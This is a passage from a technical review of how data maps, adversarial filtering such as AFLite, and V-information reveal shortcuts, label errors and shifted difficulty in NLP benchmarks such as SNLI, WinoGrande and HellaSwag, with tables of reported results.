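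Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, used SST-5, a dataset of film-review sentences with five sentiment labels, to test the effect of changing the model. They replaced RoBERTa with BERT, DistilBERT and an adapted version of Llama 3.1 8B, and the examples broadly kept their relative positions. Examples written by language models were less consistent across these models than human-written ones, tending to be easier for some and harder for others.

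Later experiments do not always favour the ambiguous region, though one repeat of the SNLI experiment agreed with the original result. In *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps*, Bishnu and Gondoputro (2022) used DistilRoBERTa, a smaller version of RoBERTa. It scored 89.8% on SNLI's test set after training on all the data, 88.9% with the ambiguous third, 87.9% with a random third and 82.9% with the easy third. They call the test "out-of-distribution", but it comes from the same collection as the training data, so the experiment does not show how the model performs on independent tests.

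Their hard third gave only 58.6%, whereas RoBERTa-large had scored 91.8% with its own. A weaker model presumably keeps failing on more of the data, so its least confident third may contain more examples it can't learn from. The two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

İnce, Zeraati and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Dataset Cartography for Improved Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, found the opposite pattern. They used CFQ, where a model translates questions into database queries, and COGS, where it translates sentences into logical formulas. The tests require new combinations of familiar words. Because each answer is a sequence rather than a single label, they had to redefine confidence. One of their definitions uses the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct output tokens.

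| Training data | CFQ | COGS |
|---|---|---|
| All | 38.7% | 42.5% |
| Random third | 34.0% | 18.7% |
| Easiest third | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| Most ambiguous third | 17.7% | 3.3% |
| Hardest third | 36.6% | 53.5% |

With two other definitions of confidence, the ambiguous third of COGS gave 20% and 27%, still far below the hard third. İnce and colleagues point out that programs generated these two datasets, so the datasets contain no crowd workers' errors. Their hard examples would then be difficult but correct, which could explain why they were so useful. However, İnce and colleagues also trained their models from scratch, without pretraining on unlabelled text, which could also have affected the result.

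Lago and colleagues likewise found that the best subset depended on the task. Even the third of examples with the highest confidence made good training data when people had written them, but it usually gave weaker results for examples written by language models, where selecting by high correctness worked better. They also prompted the language models to write ambiguous examples, but no prompt had a consistent effect on the resulting maps.

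### Hard examples and wrong labels

In one hard-to-learn SNLI pair, the premise describes pedestrians walking down a street past a bar, and the hypothesis is "The pedestrians are outside". The pair is wrongly labelled "contradiction". To find out how common such errors are, Swayamdipta and colleagues first flipped the labels of 1% of WinoGrande's training problems, about 400. They chose easy ones because these were the least likely to be mislabelled already. When they retrained RoBERTa, the flipped problems moved towards low confidence, and some also became more variable.

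The researchers then trained a linear classifier to recognise flipped problems from confidence alone, and it reached an F1 of 100%. A classifier that used only variability reached 70%. They applied the confidence classifier to the original data and sampled both flagged and unflagged problems. Two of the researchers relabelled the sample without seeing the original labels.

| Dataset | Flagged by the classifier | Flagged sample: mislabelled or ambiguous | Unflagged sample: mislabelled or ambiguous |
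|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 31 of about 40,000 | 67% | 13% |
| SNLI | About 15,000 of 500,000 | 76% | 4% |

Very low confidence is therefore a good reason to recheck an example, but the classifier seems to miss most of the faulty ones. If 13% of the unflagged WinoGrande problems are mislabelled or ambiguous, there are about 5,000 of them, compared with about 21 among the flagged problems. This estimate is rough because the samples were small. The paper reports sampling 50 examples from each group, but only 31 WinoGrande problems were flagged, so that sample must have been smaller. The classifier probably misses so many because it learned from flipped labels on easy problems, which are unusually obvious errors.

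Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) also warn in *VariErr NLI* that artificial errors tend to be easy to spot, and they tested detection methods on real ones. They took 500 MultiNLI pairs whose earlier annotators had disagreed. Four annotators gave each pair one or more labels and explained each choice. At least a month later, they judged whether the explanations made sense, without being told who had written them. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation. By this standard, 129 of the 878 labels were errors, and the remaining differences between labels counted as legitimate disagreement.

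Automatic methods, including two scores based on data maps, then had to rank the labels from most to least likely to be wrong. The methods did significantly worse than people and GPT-4, and GPT-4 did worse than people. The pairs make this a demanding test, but it shows why low confidence is hard to read as a sign of error. On SNLI's development set, Swayamdipta and colleagues found that confidence closely followed how much the five annotators agreed. An example may therefore have low confidence because its label is wrong or because reasonable people would choose different labels.

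Removing hard examples doesn't reliably improve a model either. Shevchenko and Bruches fine-tuned a Russian version of BERT on three datasets, before and after deleting the examples with the lowest confidence. They also deleted the same number at random for comparison.

| Dataset | Share deleted | F1, all data | F1, low-confidence examples deleted | F1, random examples deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
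| Emotions (49,123 examples) | 9.3% | 0.935 | 0.926 | 0.924 |
| Acceptable sentences (8,524) | 14.5% | 0.664 | 0.644 | 0.630 |
| Entailment (2,337) | 11.0% | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.585 |

Deleting low-confidence examples was better than random deletion every time, but never better than keeping everything. Shevchenko and Bruches ran each experiment with only one random seed, and the entailment test has about 290 questions. Losing a random 11% of the training data seems unlikely to lower the score by 6 points, so the last row is probably very noisy. They also tried Confident Learning, which looks for label errors using held-out predictions. It deleted 35% of the entailment data and raised F1 to 0.658, a gain small enough to be chance.

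Other recent papers treat hard examples differently. *Smart Cuts* (2025) prunes them when selecting training data for software vulnerability detectors. *Hidden Cartographer* (2026) selects examples for training language models to follow instructions. It combines confidence and variability in a single score and penalises examples far from the median on either. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) uses data maps to pick images of digits from all three regions for people to label.

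### What makes an example easy

High confidence indicates that a model learned an example's label early and reliably, but not how. In one of SNLI's easy pairs, the premise describes a girl examining a rock with digging tools, and the hypothesis describes two men drafting a speech. The contradiction itself is simple, because anyone who compares the two sentences can tell that they describe different scenes.

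In one easy WinoGrande problem, a man buys roses instead of carnations because they were more beautiful, and the model must decide which flowers were more beautiful. It could do so by understanding why people choose things, or by matching the positive word "beautiful" with the flowers the man bought, much like the word matching in the monkey problem that AFLite deleted. RoBERTa's confidence is high either way, so the map doesn't show which method it used.

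Shortcuts affect which region an example falls in. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) used a deliberately weak model to find examples that superficial patterns might solve, then plotted three groups of 10,000 examples. Those the weak model got right with high confidence fell in the easy region, those it got wrong with high confidence fell in the hard region, and those on which it had low confidence fell mostly in the ambiguous region. *Understanding Out-of-distribution* (2021) found that training examples that contradict the word-overlap rule either stayed in the hard region or moved towards the ambiguous one. This fits Gardner and colleagues' finding of fewer word artifacts among ambiguous examples.

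Not every easy example contains a shortcut, because a weak model also gets simple examples right. Deleting the whole easy region would remove the shortcut examples along with simple ones that a model may need at the start of training. Researchers have to change the model's input to find out whether a cue is enough to predict the label.

### Measuring what part of the input contributes

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, measure how much an input helps a particular type of model to predict the label. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a family of models, such as all the versions of BERT that fine-tuning can produce. They fine-tune one model, $g'$, on the inputs and labels. They fine-tune another, $g$, on the labels with an empty input $\varnothing$, so that it can learn only how common each label is. The *pointwise $\mathcal{V}$-information*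 (PVI) of a held-out example is

$$\text{PVI}(x \to y) = \log_2 g'[x](y) - \log_2 g[\varnothing](y),$$

where $g'[x](y)$ is the probability that $g'$ gives to the correct label. The average over the held-out data estimates the $\mathcal{V}$-information of the whole dataset, in bits.

With three equally common labels, $g$ gives each a probability of 1/3. If $g'$ gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the example's PVI is $\log_2(0.9 \times 3)$, or 1.43 bits. If $g'$ gives the correct label 0.05, the PVI is −2.74 bits, so the model would have done better without the input. The maximum PVI is $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits.

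PVI closely follows confidence on an SNLI data map. Easy examples have the highest average PVI and hard ones the lowest, and some of the examples with the lowest PVI are again mislabelled. On SNLI, PVI values from different training runs of BERT correlate above 0.87. They are less stable on CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, where correlations between different models are 0.40 to 0.65.

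Unlike a data map, this method can show which part of the input is useful. Ethayarajh and colleagues changed the SNLI inputs in several ways and fine-tuned BERT again each time. The table gives the average PVI in bits for each label.

| Input | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences | 1.19 | 1.06 | 1.31 |
| Both sentences, words shuffled | 1.13 | 0.98 | 1.22 |
| Hypothesis only | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
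| Only words that occur in both sentences | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Premise only | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

Shuffling the words preserved at least 92% of the information, so BERT can do well on SNLI with little use of word order. The hypothesis alone provides about half of the information. In a dataset of hateful and offensive posts, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the full text provided 0.724 bits and that 50 potentially offensive words accounted for 0.490 of them.

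The $\mathcal{V}$-information in separate parts of the input doesn't add up to the total. The premise alone is useless for predicting the label, because SNLI's workers wrote a hypothesis for each label for every caption. But adding the premise to the hypothesis gives BERT another 0.62 bits on average. Measuring $\mathcal{V}$-information for the hypothesis alone would therefore miss the earlier shortcut with code words, just as a hypothesis-only baseline does.

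Researchers continue to use PVI mainly as a measure of difficulty. *The Gray Area* (2026) applied it to moderators' decisions about Reddit comments. *Quality over Quantity* (2025) used it to shrink training sets, but cautions that an example's difficulty is not the same as its usefulness for training.

PVI can't reliably show whether a model solved a particular example with a shortcut. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn against comparing different parts of the input for the same example, because each part's PVI comes from a separate model fine-tuned on the whole dataset. In their example, shuffling the words lowered the average PVI but raised it for a neutral SNLI pair about children running around a pole.

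## Whether filtered data are free of shortcuts

Filtering can remove a shortcut, leave it working or create a new one. To tell these outcomes apart, we can compare how often a label $y$ accompanies a cue $c$ with how common that label is overall. Call the difference the cue's lean:

$$L(y, c) = P(y \mid c) - P(y).$$

Filtering has removed a shortcut if a positive lean falls to about zero, left it in place if the lean stays positive, and created one if the lean becomes positive only after filtering. The same word can show two of these outcomes for different labels, because deleting examples with one label raises the shares of the others. Filtering can also change $P(y)$, so a model's score on filtered data is hard to interpret without knowing the new mix of labels.

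### Evidence that filtering removes cues

Gardner and colleagues took the SNLI pairs from the ambiguous region of a data map, discarded some to balance the labels, and compared the rest with a random sample of the same size. Their z-test flagged far fewer words among the ambiguous pairs. The reduction included common words that lean slightly toward one label as well as obvious giveaways. The samples needed to be the same size because the same lean gives a smaller $z$ in a smaller dataset.

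But the test can't flag a word that has disappeared, and is less likely to flag one that has become rare. Gardner and colleagues note that filtering can effectively eliminate a word such as "nobody", which almost always appears with the same label. Some of the improvement may therefore come from removing words rather than balancing them across labels. The test also doesn't cover combinations of words.

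AFLite deletes some clear examples of artifacts. In one deleted contradiction, a cat is not catching a treat, and "cat" and "not" are two of the best-known contradiction words. In another, a woman is preparing to sleep on a treadmill. In a deleted neutral hypothesis, three men are watching tennis because their brother is playing.

To measure the effect on the whole dataset, Le Bras and colleagues trained models on the hypotheses alone, before and after filtering. They also trained a classifier that used only the PMI between words and labels. They ran AFLite with embeddings from three different models, the weakest being ESIM.

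| Classifier | Full SNLI | Random 92,000 | Filtered with ESIM (138,000) | Filtered with BERT (109,000) | Filtered with RoBERTa (92,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 53.6% | 49.5% | 48.5% |
| BERT, hypothesis only | 71.5% | 70.1% | 52.3% | 46.4% | 48.4% |
| Word PMI only | 54.5% | 52.0% | 41.1% | 41.5% | 41.9% |

Filtering with RoBERTa lowered RoBERTa's hypothesis-only accuracy by 23.5 points, and the smaller training set explains less than two of those points. These classifiers were trained on filtered data, so they could have learned any patterns that remained. The drop is therefore good evidence that the hypotheses contain much less information about the labels after filtering.

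### How much of the hypothesis cue remains

The 15-point gap between 33.3% and 48.5% would measure the remaining shortcut only if the three labels were still equally common. Le Bras and colleagues don't report the share of the most common label, but they mention that the filtered data contain many more neutral pairs than contradictions. If 45% of the pairs were neutral, always answering "neutral" would score 45%, and the hypotheses would add only 3.5 points.

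The PMI classifier's score of 41.9% suggests that the most common label's share is no more than about 42%, since any classifier can match that share by always predicting that label. If so, the hypotheses add at least 6 points. But PMI divides out how common each label is, so the classifier may not have learned to fall back on the most common one.

AFLite also removed only some of the shortcuts in two other datasets. RoBERTa's hypothesis-only accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 60.3% to 44.4%. On QNLI, where the model was given the candidate answer without the question, accuracy fell only from 63.9% to 59.4%. (These figures again assume that the paper's table swaps the two dataset names.) If QNLI's two labels were still about equally common after filtering, AFLite removed only about a third of the model's advantage over guessing.

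A hypothesis-only model's gain over always guessing the most common label could also come from a shortcut that filtering created. One could check by training a model on the original hypotheses and testing it on the filtered ones. Cues that survived filtering would help this model, while cues that filtering had tied to a different label would mislead it. The scores above don't distinguish between these two kinds of cue, because each model was trained and tested on the same kind of data.

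### How deleting examples creates a shortcut

Gururangan and colleagues describe how filtering can change which label a word predicts. If a team deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the remaining examples with "no" are mostly neutral or entailed, so the word becomes evidence against contradiction. They suggest balancing artifacts across the labels instead of eliminating them.

Suppose a large dataset has three equally common labels, and 1,000 of its hypotheses contain "no": 800 contradictions, 120 neutrals and 80 entailments. Deleting all 800 contradictions removes the lean towards contradiction, but 60% of the remaining 200 hypotheses are neutral. The neutral share of hypotheses containing "no" has therefore risen from about 21 points below its share of the whole dataset to about 27 points above it.

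AFLite's repeated rounds can avoid this if each round deletes few enough examples. Suppose the linear classifiers can use only the word "no", and they give every hypothesis containing it the label that was most common among such hypotheses in their training data. If one label is clearly ahead, all its examples score close to 1 and AFLite deletes some of them. If two labels are tied for first, different random partitions favour different labels, so the scores fall below the threshold of 0.75 and AFLite stops deleting examples with "no". Suppose also that AFLite keeps running because it has enough examples to delete in the rest of the dataset, but every slice in the table comes from the hypotheses with "no".

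| What the filter does | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment | Best guess from "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 800 | 120 | 80 | Contradiction, 80% |
| Deletes 40 per round, 14 rounds | 240 | 120 | 80 | Contradiction, 55% |
| Deletes 40 per round, 17 rounds | 120 | 120 | 80 | Contradiction or neutral, 37.5% |
| Deletes up to 400 per round, 2 rounds | 0 | 120 | 80 | Neutral, 60% |
| Deletes up to 400 per round, 3 rounds | 0 | 0 | 80 | Entailment, 100% |
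| Deletes up to 400 per round, 4 rounds | 0 | 0 | 0 | The word is gone |

With small slices, the filter stops near balance, though "no" still makes entailment a little less likely. If the dataset reaches its minimum size first, as in the second row, part of the original shortcut remains. With large slices, the filter removes too many examples of one label, then too many of another, until none of the remaining examples contain "no".

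Real data will be less extreme, because the classifiers use many cues at once and each slice is spread over many words. Le Bras and colleagues deleted up to 10,000 SNLI examples per round, about 2% of the dataset. A slice of that size could still contain every occurrence of a word that appears a few hundred times. With artificial data, they deleted one point at a time, which makes overshooting much less likely but would take far too long on SNLI.

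### Splitting the filtered data at random

If a team randomly splits the filtered examples, a cue will occur with each label in the same proportions, on average, in the training and test sets, as it would with unfiltered data. Suppose the filter leaves 200 examples whose hypotheses contain "no", of which 120 are labeled neutral and 80 entailment. A model that learns to answer "neutral" whenever the hypothesis contains "no" will then be right on about 60% of the test examples with that word.

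Testing on the unfiltered data would expose this rule but would not expose some others. The table compares this rule with the one left over when the filter stopped at 240 contradictions. The figures are expected accuracies on hypotheses that contain "no".

| Rule learned from the filtered data | Test split from the filtered data | Original data | Test with "no" equally common under each label |
|---|---|---|---|
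| Created: "no" means neutral | 60% | 12% | 33% |
| Remaining: "no" means contradiction | 55% | 80% | 33% |

On the original data, a model that uses the created shortcut scores below chance, but one that uses the remaining shortcut scores even higher than on the filtered test. Both shortcuts score at chance only on the last test. Le Bras and colleagues say AFLite keeps the training and test distributions identical, so they find the large drop in accuracy especially surprising. Because the distributions are identical, a filtered test also cannot detect the shortcuts it shares with its training set.

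### Could a filter remove every shortcut?

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing a dataset can't remove every shortcut. The four phrases in their toy training set ("very good", "not bad", "very bad" and "not good") are balanced for single words, but a model can still memorise the word pairs, which leaves it guessing when the input is just "good". Removing this shortcut would require balancing pairs of words too.

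Balancing combinations of features can leave a model with nothing to learn. For example, the XOR function takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Neither input alone predicts the output, but the pair determines it. To balance the pairs, we have to add each of them again with the opposite output, so the pair no longer predicts the output either. The same happens in any dataset if we balance every combination of words up to the length of its longest text.

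The four phrases are themselves a version of XOR. A phrase is negative if it has either a negation or a negative word but not both, and positive otherwise. Balancing the pairs would therefore remove the correct rule along with the memorised phrases. This seems to be the strongest part of the argument. A filter based only on whether an example is predictable can't distinguish a model that has learned negation from one that has memorised "not bad".

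Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate degree of balancing would remove all the shortcuts while leaving enough for a model to learn from, and whether an algorithm could find it. They also accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalisation. A person who knows the task could balance particular combinations, such as word overlap with the premise, without balancing negation.

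Even checking all the word pairs would be difficult. SNLI's vocabulary of about 28,000 words allows some 390 million possible pairs. A seven-word hypothesis contains 21 pairs, so 550,000 hypotheses of that length contain fewer than 12 million. Most possible pairs never occur, and many others occur too rarely for a z-test to detect whether they favor a label, though a model might still learn from them collectively.

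### What it means when models solve a filtered benchmark

Schwartz and Stanovsky also note that developers of several benchmarks filtered out questions that were easy for the models of the time, and that larger models then essentially solved the benchmarks within a year or two. When Zellers and colleagues introduced HellaSwag, they had already argued from the example of SWAG that benchmarks cannot be static. The table also gives the human scores.

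| Benchmark | Best early baseline | Later model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 59% | 86% | 88% |
| HellaSwag | 47% | 93% | 95.6% |
| WinoGrande | 79% | 90% | 94.0% |

Scores on ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension dataset, rose from 47% to 94%, and on DROP from 47 to 88 F1. Schwartz and Stanovsky say that the models often outperformed people, but on the three benchmarks in the table the models scored 2 to 4 points below people. Schwartz and Stanovsky see these gains as part of an arms race in which stronger filters lead to models that exploit subtler correlations.

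A high score doesn't show how a model got it. Larger models may have found the remaining shortcuts, become better at the intended task, or both. Researchers can test for shortcuts by removing the information a question is supposed to require. A model that relies on cues in the answers should keep most of its accuracy, while a model that does the task should lose it.

On SWAG, BERT scored 74.8% when given only the endings, so cues in the endings could account for most of its 86.7% score on the full input. This may not hold for the other benchmarks, so each has to be examined separately.

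### WinoGrande with part of the sentence missing

In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested models on problems like this one: "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large." The model has to say whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase. Each problem has a twin that differs by one word and has the other answer. In this example, the twin replaces "large" with "small".

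They made two versions of the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it is too large" that nobody should be able to solve. One deletes both candidates, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large". The other keeps only the part with the pronoun, "because it is too large". The model still chooses between the trophy and the suitcase, and it can score above chance if it associates one of them with the remaining words.

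Elazar and colleagues also introduced a stricter score that gives a point only if the model gets both twins right. Guessing then scores 25% instead of 50%, and the model gets no credit for using a cue that works on just one twin. They trained RoBERTa-large on WinoGrande and tested it on WinoGrande's development set and on 273 problems from the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC). Experts wrote the WSC problems, and no algorithm filtered them.

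| Problems | Input | Each problem scored alone | Both twins right |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSC | Full sentence | 89.7% | 79.4% |
| WSC | Candidates deleted | 60.7% | 40.4% |
| WSC | Part with the pronoun | 64.9% | 33.9% |
| WinoGrande | Full sentence | 71.5% | 58.5% |
| WinoGrande | Candidates deleted | 53.1% | 31.1% |
| WinoGrande | Part with the pronoun | 53.1% | 22.3% |

WinoGrande does much better than WSC on this check. With 1,267 problems, 53.1% is only about two standard errors above chance, and the paired scores fall on either side of 25%. Any shortcut in these partial sentences is therefore weak, which agrees with the 50.0% that Sakaguchi and colleagues got from the words near the blank.

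The comparison doesn't prove that AFLite caused the difference, because crowd workers wrote WinoGrande under different rules from the WSC experts. Testing the problems that AFLite deleted would have isolated the effect of filtering. But the WSC results do show that careful writing isn't enough to remove shortcuts. In an earlier study, crowd workers identified 37 WSC problems that simple associations could solve, such as one in which a racecar, and not a school bus, was going fast. After Elazar and colleagues excluded these, RoBERTa still scored 59.9% when given only the part with the pronoun, although its paired score fell to exactly 25%.

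Elazar and colleagues doubt that high scores on such problems reflect common sense the models already had. They replaced the pronoun with the correct candidate, hid the word that differs between the twins, and had pretrained models fill it in. Without training on WinoGrande, the models did no better than chance on the paired score. The researchers conclude that most of the progress came from training on many similar problems. Their evidence covers only BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, all released by 2019, and doesn't show that these models learned a shortcut in training.

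### HellaSwag without the question

HellaSwag fares much worse. The ten models that Chizhov and colleagues tested averaged about 47% accuracy without the context, and every model beat the 25% expected from guessing. All ten chose the right ending for 18% of the questions, whereas ten independent guessers would all be right on about one question in a million. The models aren't independent, since they learned from similar text, but the endings evidently have features that many of them detect.

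Implausible wrong endings are probably part of the reason. Chizhov and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for implausible wording, and it flagged at least one wrong ending in 85.1% of the questions. One ending recommends car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". Given the context, Llama 3.2 1B scored 64% on the flagged questions and 62% overall, so it must have scored only about 51% on the rest. The original filter kept these endings because BERT-Large failed to recognize them as wrong, but a later model may recognize them.

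A model could also answer well without the context if it had seen the questions in training and remembered the endings. Chizhov and colleagues consider such contamination unlikely to be the main cause, partly because removing the context often left wrong answers unchanged too. This shows that the endings themselves influence which one a model picks, but some correct answers could still come from memory. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out contamination for models with undisclosed training data.

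Their conclusion that the question plays no decisive role in about 68% of cases is too strong. That figure is the share of predictions that stayed the same without the context. Even a model that understood every context perfectly would keep its answer whenever it had already guessed right without the context. When Qwen 2.5 32B was given all four endings together, it scored about 92% with the context and 70% without it. The endings alone can account for most of its score, but the context still added 22 points.

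Chizhov and colleagues ran the same check on other benchmarks with Gemma 3 12B.

| Benchmark | Guessing | With the question | Without the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 79.2% | 64.6% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 58.9% | 49.8% |
| PIQA | 50% | 86.4% | 77.1% |
| Global PIQA, English | 50% | 84.6% | 79.7% |

PIQA asks about everyday physical tasks, and Global PIQA is a manually corrected version with fewer language errors. On the corrected version, the model still chose well without seeing the question. WinoGrande passes again, but this version of the test is easy to pass because the options are single words such as "Robert" and "Samuel", which give the model almost no information once the sentence is removed. Elazar and colleagues' test is harder because it keeps part of the sentence.

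None of these checks can show that a model uses the context well when given it. *HellaSwag-Pro*, by Li, Li and colleagues, addresses this with seven kinds of question variant, covering 11,200 cases in two languages, and reports that some variations lead language models to wrong answers. A model with the right knowledge should cope with many such changes, although a variant can also be harder than the original question.

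### Putting the biased examples in the training set

Reif and Schwartz (2023) argue in *Fighting Bias with Bias* that filtering a training set hides its weaker biases without eliminating them, which makes it harder to develop models that can resist those biases. They instead train on the examples that follow a dataset's biases and test on the exceptions, which they call "anti-biased". They propose this split as an extra test for existing datasets and don't recommend collecting biased data on purpose.

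They identified the exceptions in three ways, each time using RoBERTa-base:

- *Hard to learn:* the examples with the lowest confidence on a data map.
- *Partial input:* the examples on which a model given only part of the input, such as the hypothesis, had the lowest confidence.
- *Minority label:* examples whose label is uncommon among similar examples. They grouped each dataset into ten clusters according to a trained model's representations, then looked for examples that didn't have their cluster's most common label.

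They removed the exceptions from the training set, leaving 79% to 87% of it, and kept only the exceptions in the test set. They did this for MultiNLI, for QQP (question pairs that may be duplicates), and for WANLI and Adversarial NLI, whose designers had tried to include fewer biased examples. The table gives RoBERTa-large's accuracy on the exceptions after training on all the data and after training without the exceptions.

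| Dataset | Hard to learn | Partial input | Minority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 59.9% → 51.7% | 79.7% → 68.2% | 71.9% → 50.5% |
| QQP | 59.4% → 49.0% | 78.6% → 60.3% | 73.5% → 31.3% |
| WANLI | 19.7% → 13.7% | 59.5% → 43.5% | 60.2% → 25.8% |
| Adversarial NLI | 14.8% → 5.8% | 34.9% → 16.0% | 44.3% → 12.3% |

The drops averaged 10.1, 15.8 and 31.8 points across the four datasets and a second model, DeBERTa-large. Removing the same number of training examples at random had little effect, so the size of the training set doesn't explain the drops. On MultiNLI's ordinary test, accuracy fell only from 90.4% to 88.4%, so a developer using that test would hardly notice that the model had become much worse at handling exceptions.

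The drops between the two training sets are more informative than the low scores, because many hard-to-learn examples have wrong or debatable labels, which would lower even a perfect model's score. The minority-label drops, however, partly result from how the split is made. On MultiNLI and QQP, every training cluster contains a single label once the exceptions are removed, so the cluster perfectly predicts the label in training and always predicts the wrong one in the test. In the earlier example, a model would train only on the 800 contradictions with "no" and be tested on the other 200 hypotheses. Removing the counterexamples strengthens existing shortcuts, so a large drop doesn't show how much a model relied on them in the original data.

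Results on HANS, which Reif and Schwartz didn't use to choose the examples they removed, confirm that the training had a real effect. RoBERTa-large trained on all of MultiNLI got 56.5% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right. Trained without the minority-label examples, it got only 2.9% right, while its accuracy on the entailed pairs stayed at 99.8%. It had apparently learned to answer "entailment" almost every time the two sentences shared their words.

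Returning 20% of the minority-label examples to the training set recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Returning 70% still didn't bring accuracy back to its original level, so the first counterexamples help more than later ones.

Reif and Schwartz's experiments show a limit of filtering, which can change the proportions of the examples a team has collected but can't supply missing counterexamples. When they trained on only the most ambiguous third of the biased training data, accuracy on MultiNLI's minority-label exceptions rose only from 50.5% to 51.4%, compared with 71.9% after training on the full training set. On QQP it rose from 31.3% to 32.5%, compared with 73.5%. The experiments don't directly test the claim that filtering hides weak biases. That would require developing methods on filtered and on amplified data and seeing which ones worked better elsewhere.

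## What filtering changes besides shortcuts

AFLite gives an example the same predictability score whether its classifiers succeed through a shortcut or because the example is easy. For instance, it deleted a correctly labelled SNLI pair in which the premise is about a little girl with a hat and the hypothesis, "The girl is wearing a hat", is a valid inference. It also keeps the examples on which the classifiers fail, whether these are subtle, ambiguous or mislabelled. Filtering therefore also changes how hard the data are for people and how many of the labels are wrong.

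### People find the filtered data harder too

Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI with embeddings from ESIM, BERT and RoBERTa in turn. The table gives accuracy on the development set for people and for three models, each trained on data filtered in the same way.

| Filtering model | People | ESIM with ELMo | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 88.7% | 91.3% | 92.6% |
| ESIM | 82.3% | 61.5% | 74.7% | 78.9% |
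| BERT | 80.3% | 54.2% | 61.8% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa | 77.8% | 51.9% | 57.0% | 62.6% |

Human accuracy fell by 10.3 points with the strongest filter. Le Bras and colleagues accept that removing examples with spurious correlations may also remove genuinely easy ones, and they suggest that future methods take human performance into account. They reply that model accuracy falls much further. RoBERTa lost 30 points on the same data, going from 4.5 points above people to 15.2 points below them.

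This comparison favours people in two ways. AFLite selected the examples because classifiers got them wrong, not because people did, and the human score cannot fall below a certain level.

Le Bras and colleagues calculated the human score from the five labels that SNLI's workers gave each development pair. The correct label is the one that at least three of the five workers chose. If the score is the share of individual labels that match the correct one, it cannot fall below 60%, while a model's score can fall to zero. The average pair would then have had about 0.6 dissenting labels out of five before filtering and 1.1 afterwards, so disagreement would have nearly doubled.

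Some of the pairs that AFLite kept show why people might disagree about the labels. In one, an older gentleman speaks at a podium, and the hypothesis that a man is giving a speech is labeled "neutral", though many readers would call it entailed. In another, a child kicks a football towards the goal, and the hypothesis that a player is passing the ball is labeled "contradiction". Le Bras and colleagues describe the kept examples as slightly more challenging and more nuanced, but the labels of at least these two are also debatable.

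### The filtering model affects the ranking

RoBERTa's score on filtered SNLI ranges from 62.6% to 78.9%, depending on which model did the filtering. The choice of filtering model also affects RoBERTa's lead over BERT, which is 1.3 points on the full data, 4.2 after filtering with ESIM and 9.6 after filtering with BERT, but only 5.6 after filtering with RoBERTa. This suggests that each model does worse than it otherwise would on data it helped to filter, although the training sets also differed.

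Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested this on a larger scale, with 18 pretrained language models and four datasets: SNLI, MultiNLI, and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. They filtered each validation set with each of the 18 models, using linear classifiers that had seen only training examples. They separately fine-tuned all 18 models on the full training data and scored them on every filtered set.

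Stronger filtering models produced tests that were harder for almost all the models evaluated. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on MultiNLI before filtering. After the strongest model, a version of DeBERTa, filtered the data, none scored above 45%. Scores on the two commonsense tests fell less and mostly stayed well above chance.

The models' ranking also depended on which model did the filtering, especially on SNLI and MultiNLI. Phang and colleagues point out that this need not mean the tests are biased, because with the strongest filters all the models scored between about 35% and 45%. With 18 models in that ten-point range, neighbouring scores are about 0.6 points apart on average. If a filter left 1,000 pairs, each score would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance could reorder many of the models.

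Nearly every model ranked lower on the test set it had been used to filter, typically by several places, and none ranked higher. The weakest models kept their rank because they could not fall any further. Chance is a poor explanation for this pattern, since random reordering would have moved weak models up about as often as it moved strong ones down.

Le Bras and colleagues' image results look different. They filtered ImageNet with embeddings from EfficientNet-B7, which still scored highest of the eight networks they tested. It also lost the fewest points, 20.9, while the others lost 21.5 to 31.5. These networks had also trained on filtered images, and their scores of 47% to 64% left more room for real differences to show than the narrow range on SNLI and MultiNLI. A model used for filtering therefore doesn't always lose its rank. But the experiment filtered with only one model, so it can't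 show whether EfficientNet-B7 would have had a bigger lead under another filter.

People can produce the same penalty by writing examples to fool a particular model. Adversarial NLI targeted BERT-Large in its first round and RoBERTa-Large in the next two. Phang and colleagues fine-tuned 18 models on SNLI and MultiNLI and tested them on this data. In the last two rounds, most models scored near chance and the largest DeBERTa models did better, but RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below chance. Only two of the 18 models had served as targets, so Phang and colleagues draw no strong conclusion. They advise researchers to test many models and not to judge a dataset's difficulty by the model used to build it.

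Combining several filtering models might spread the penalty more evenly, but it would not fix the unusually low agreement between annotators on the remaining pairs. Phang and colleagues found this low agreement with every filtering model on SNLI and MultiNLI. Stronger filtering models generally left pairs with lower agreement, whereas the pairs that AFLite removed in the first round had consistently high agreement. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining pairs were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggest collecting more labels for such pairs and testing whether a model predicts the whole distribution of human answers.

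### Why wrong answers pile up
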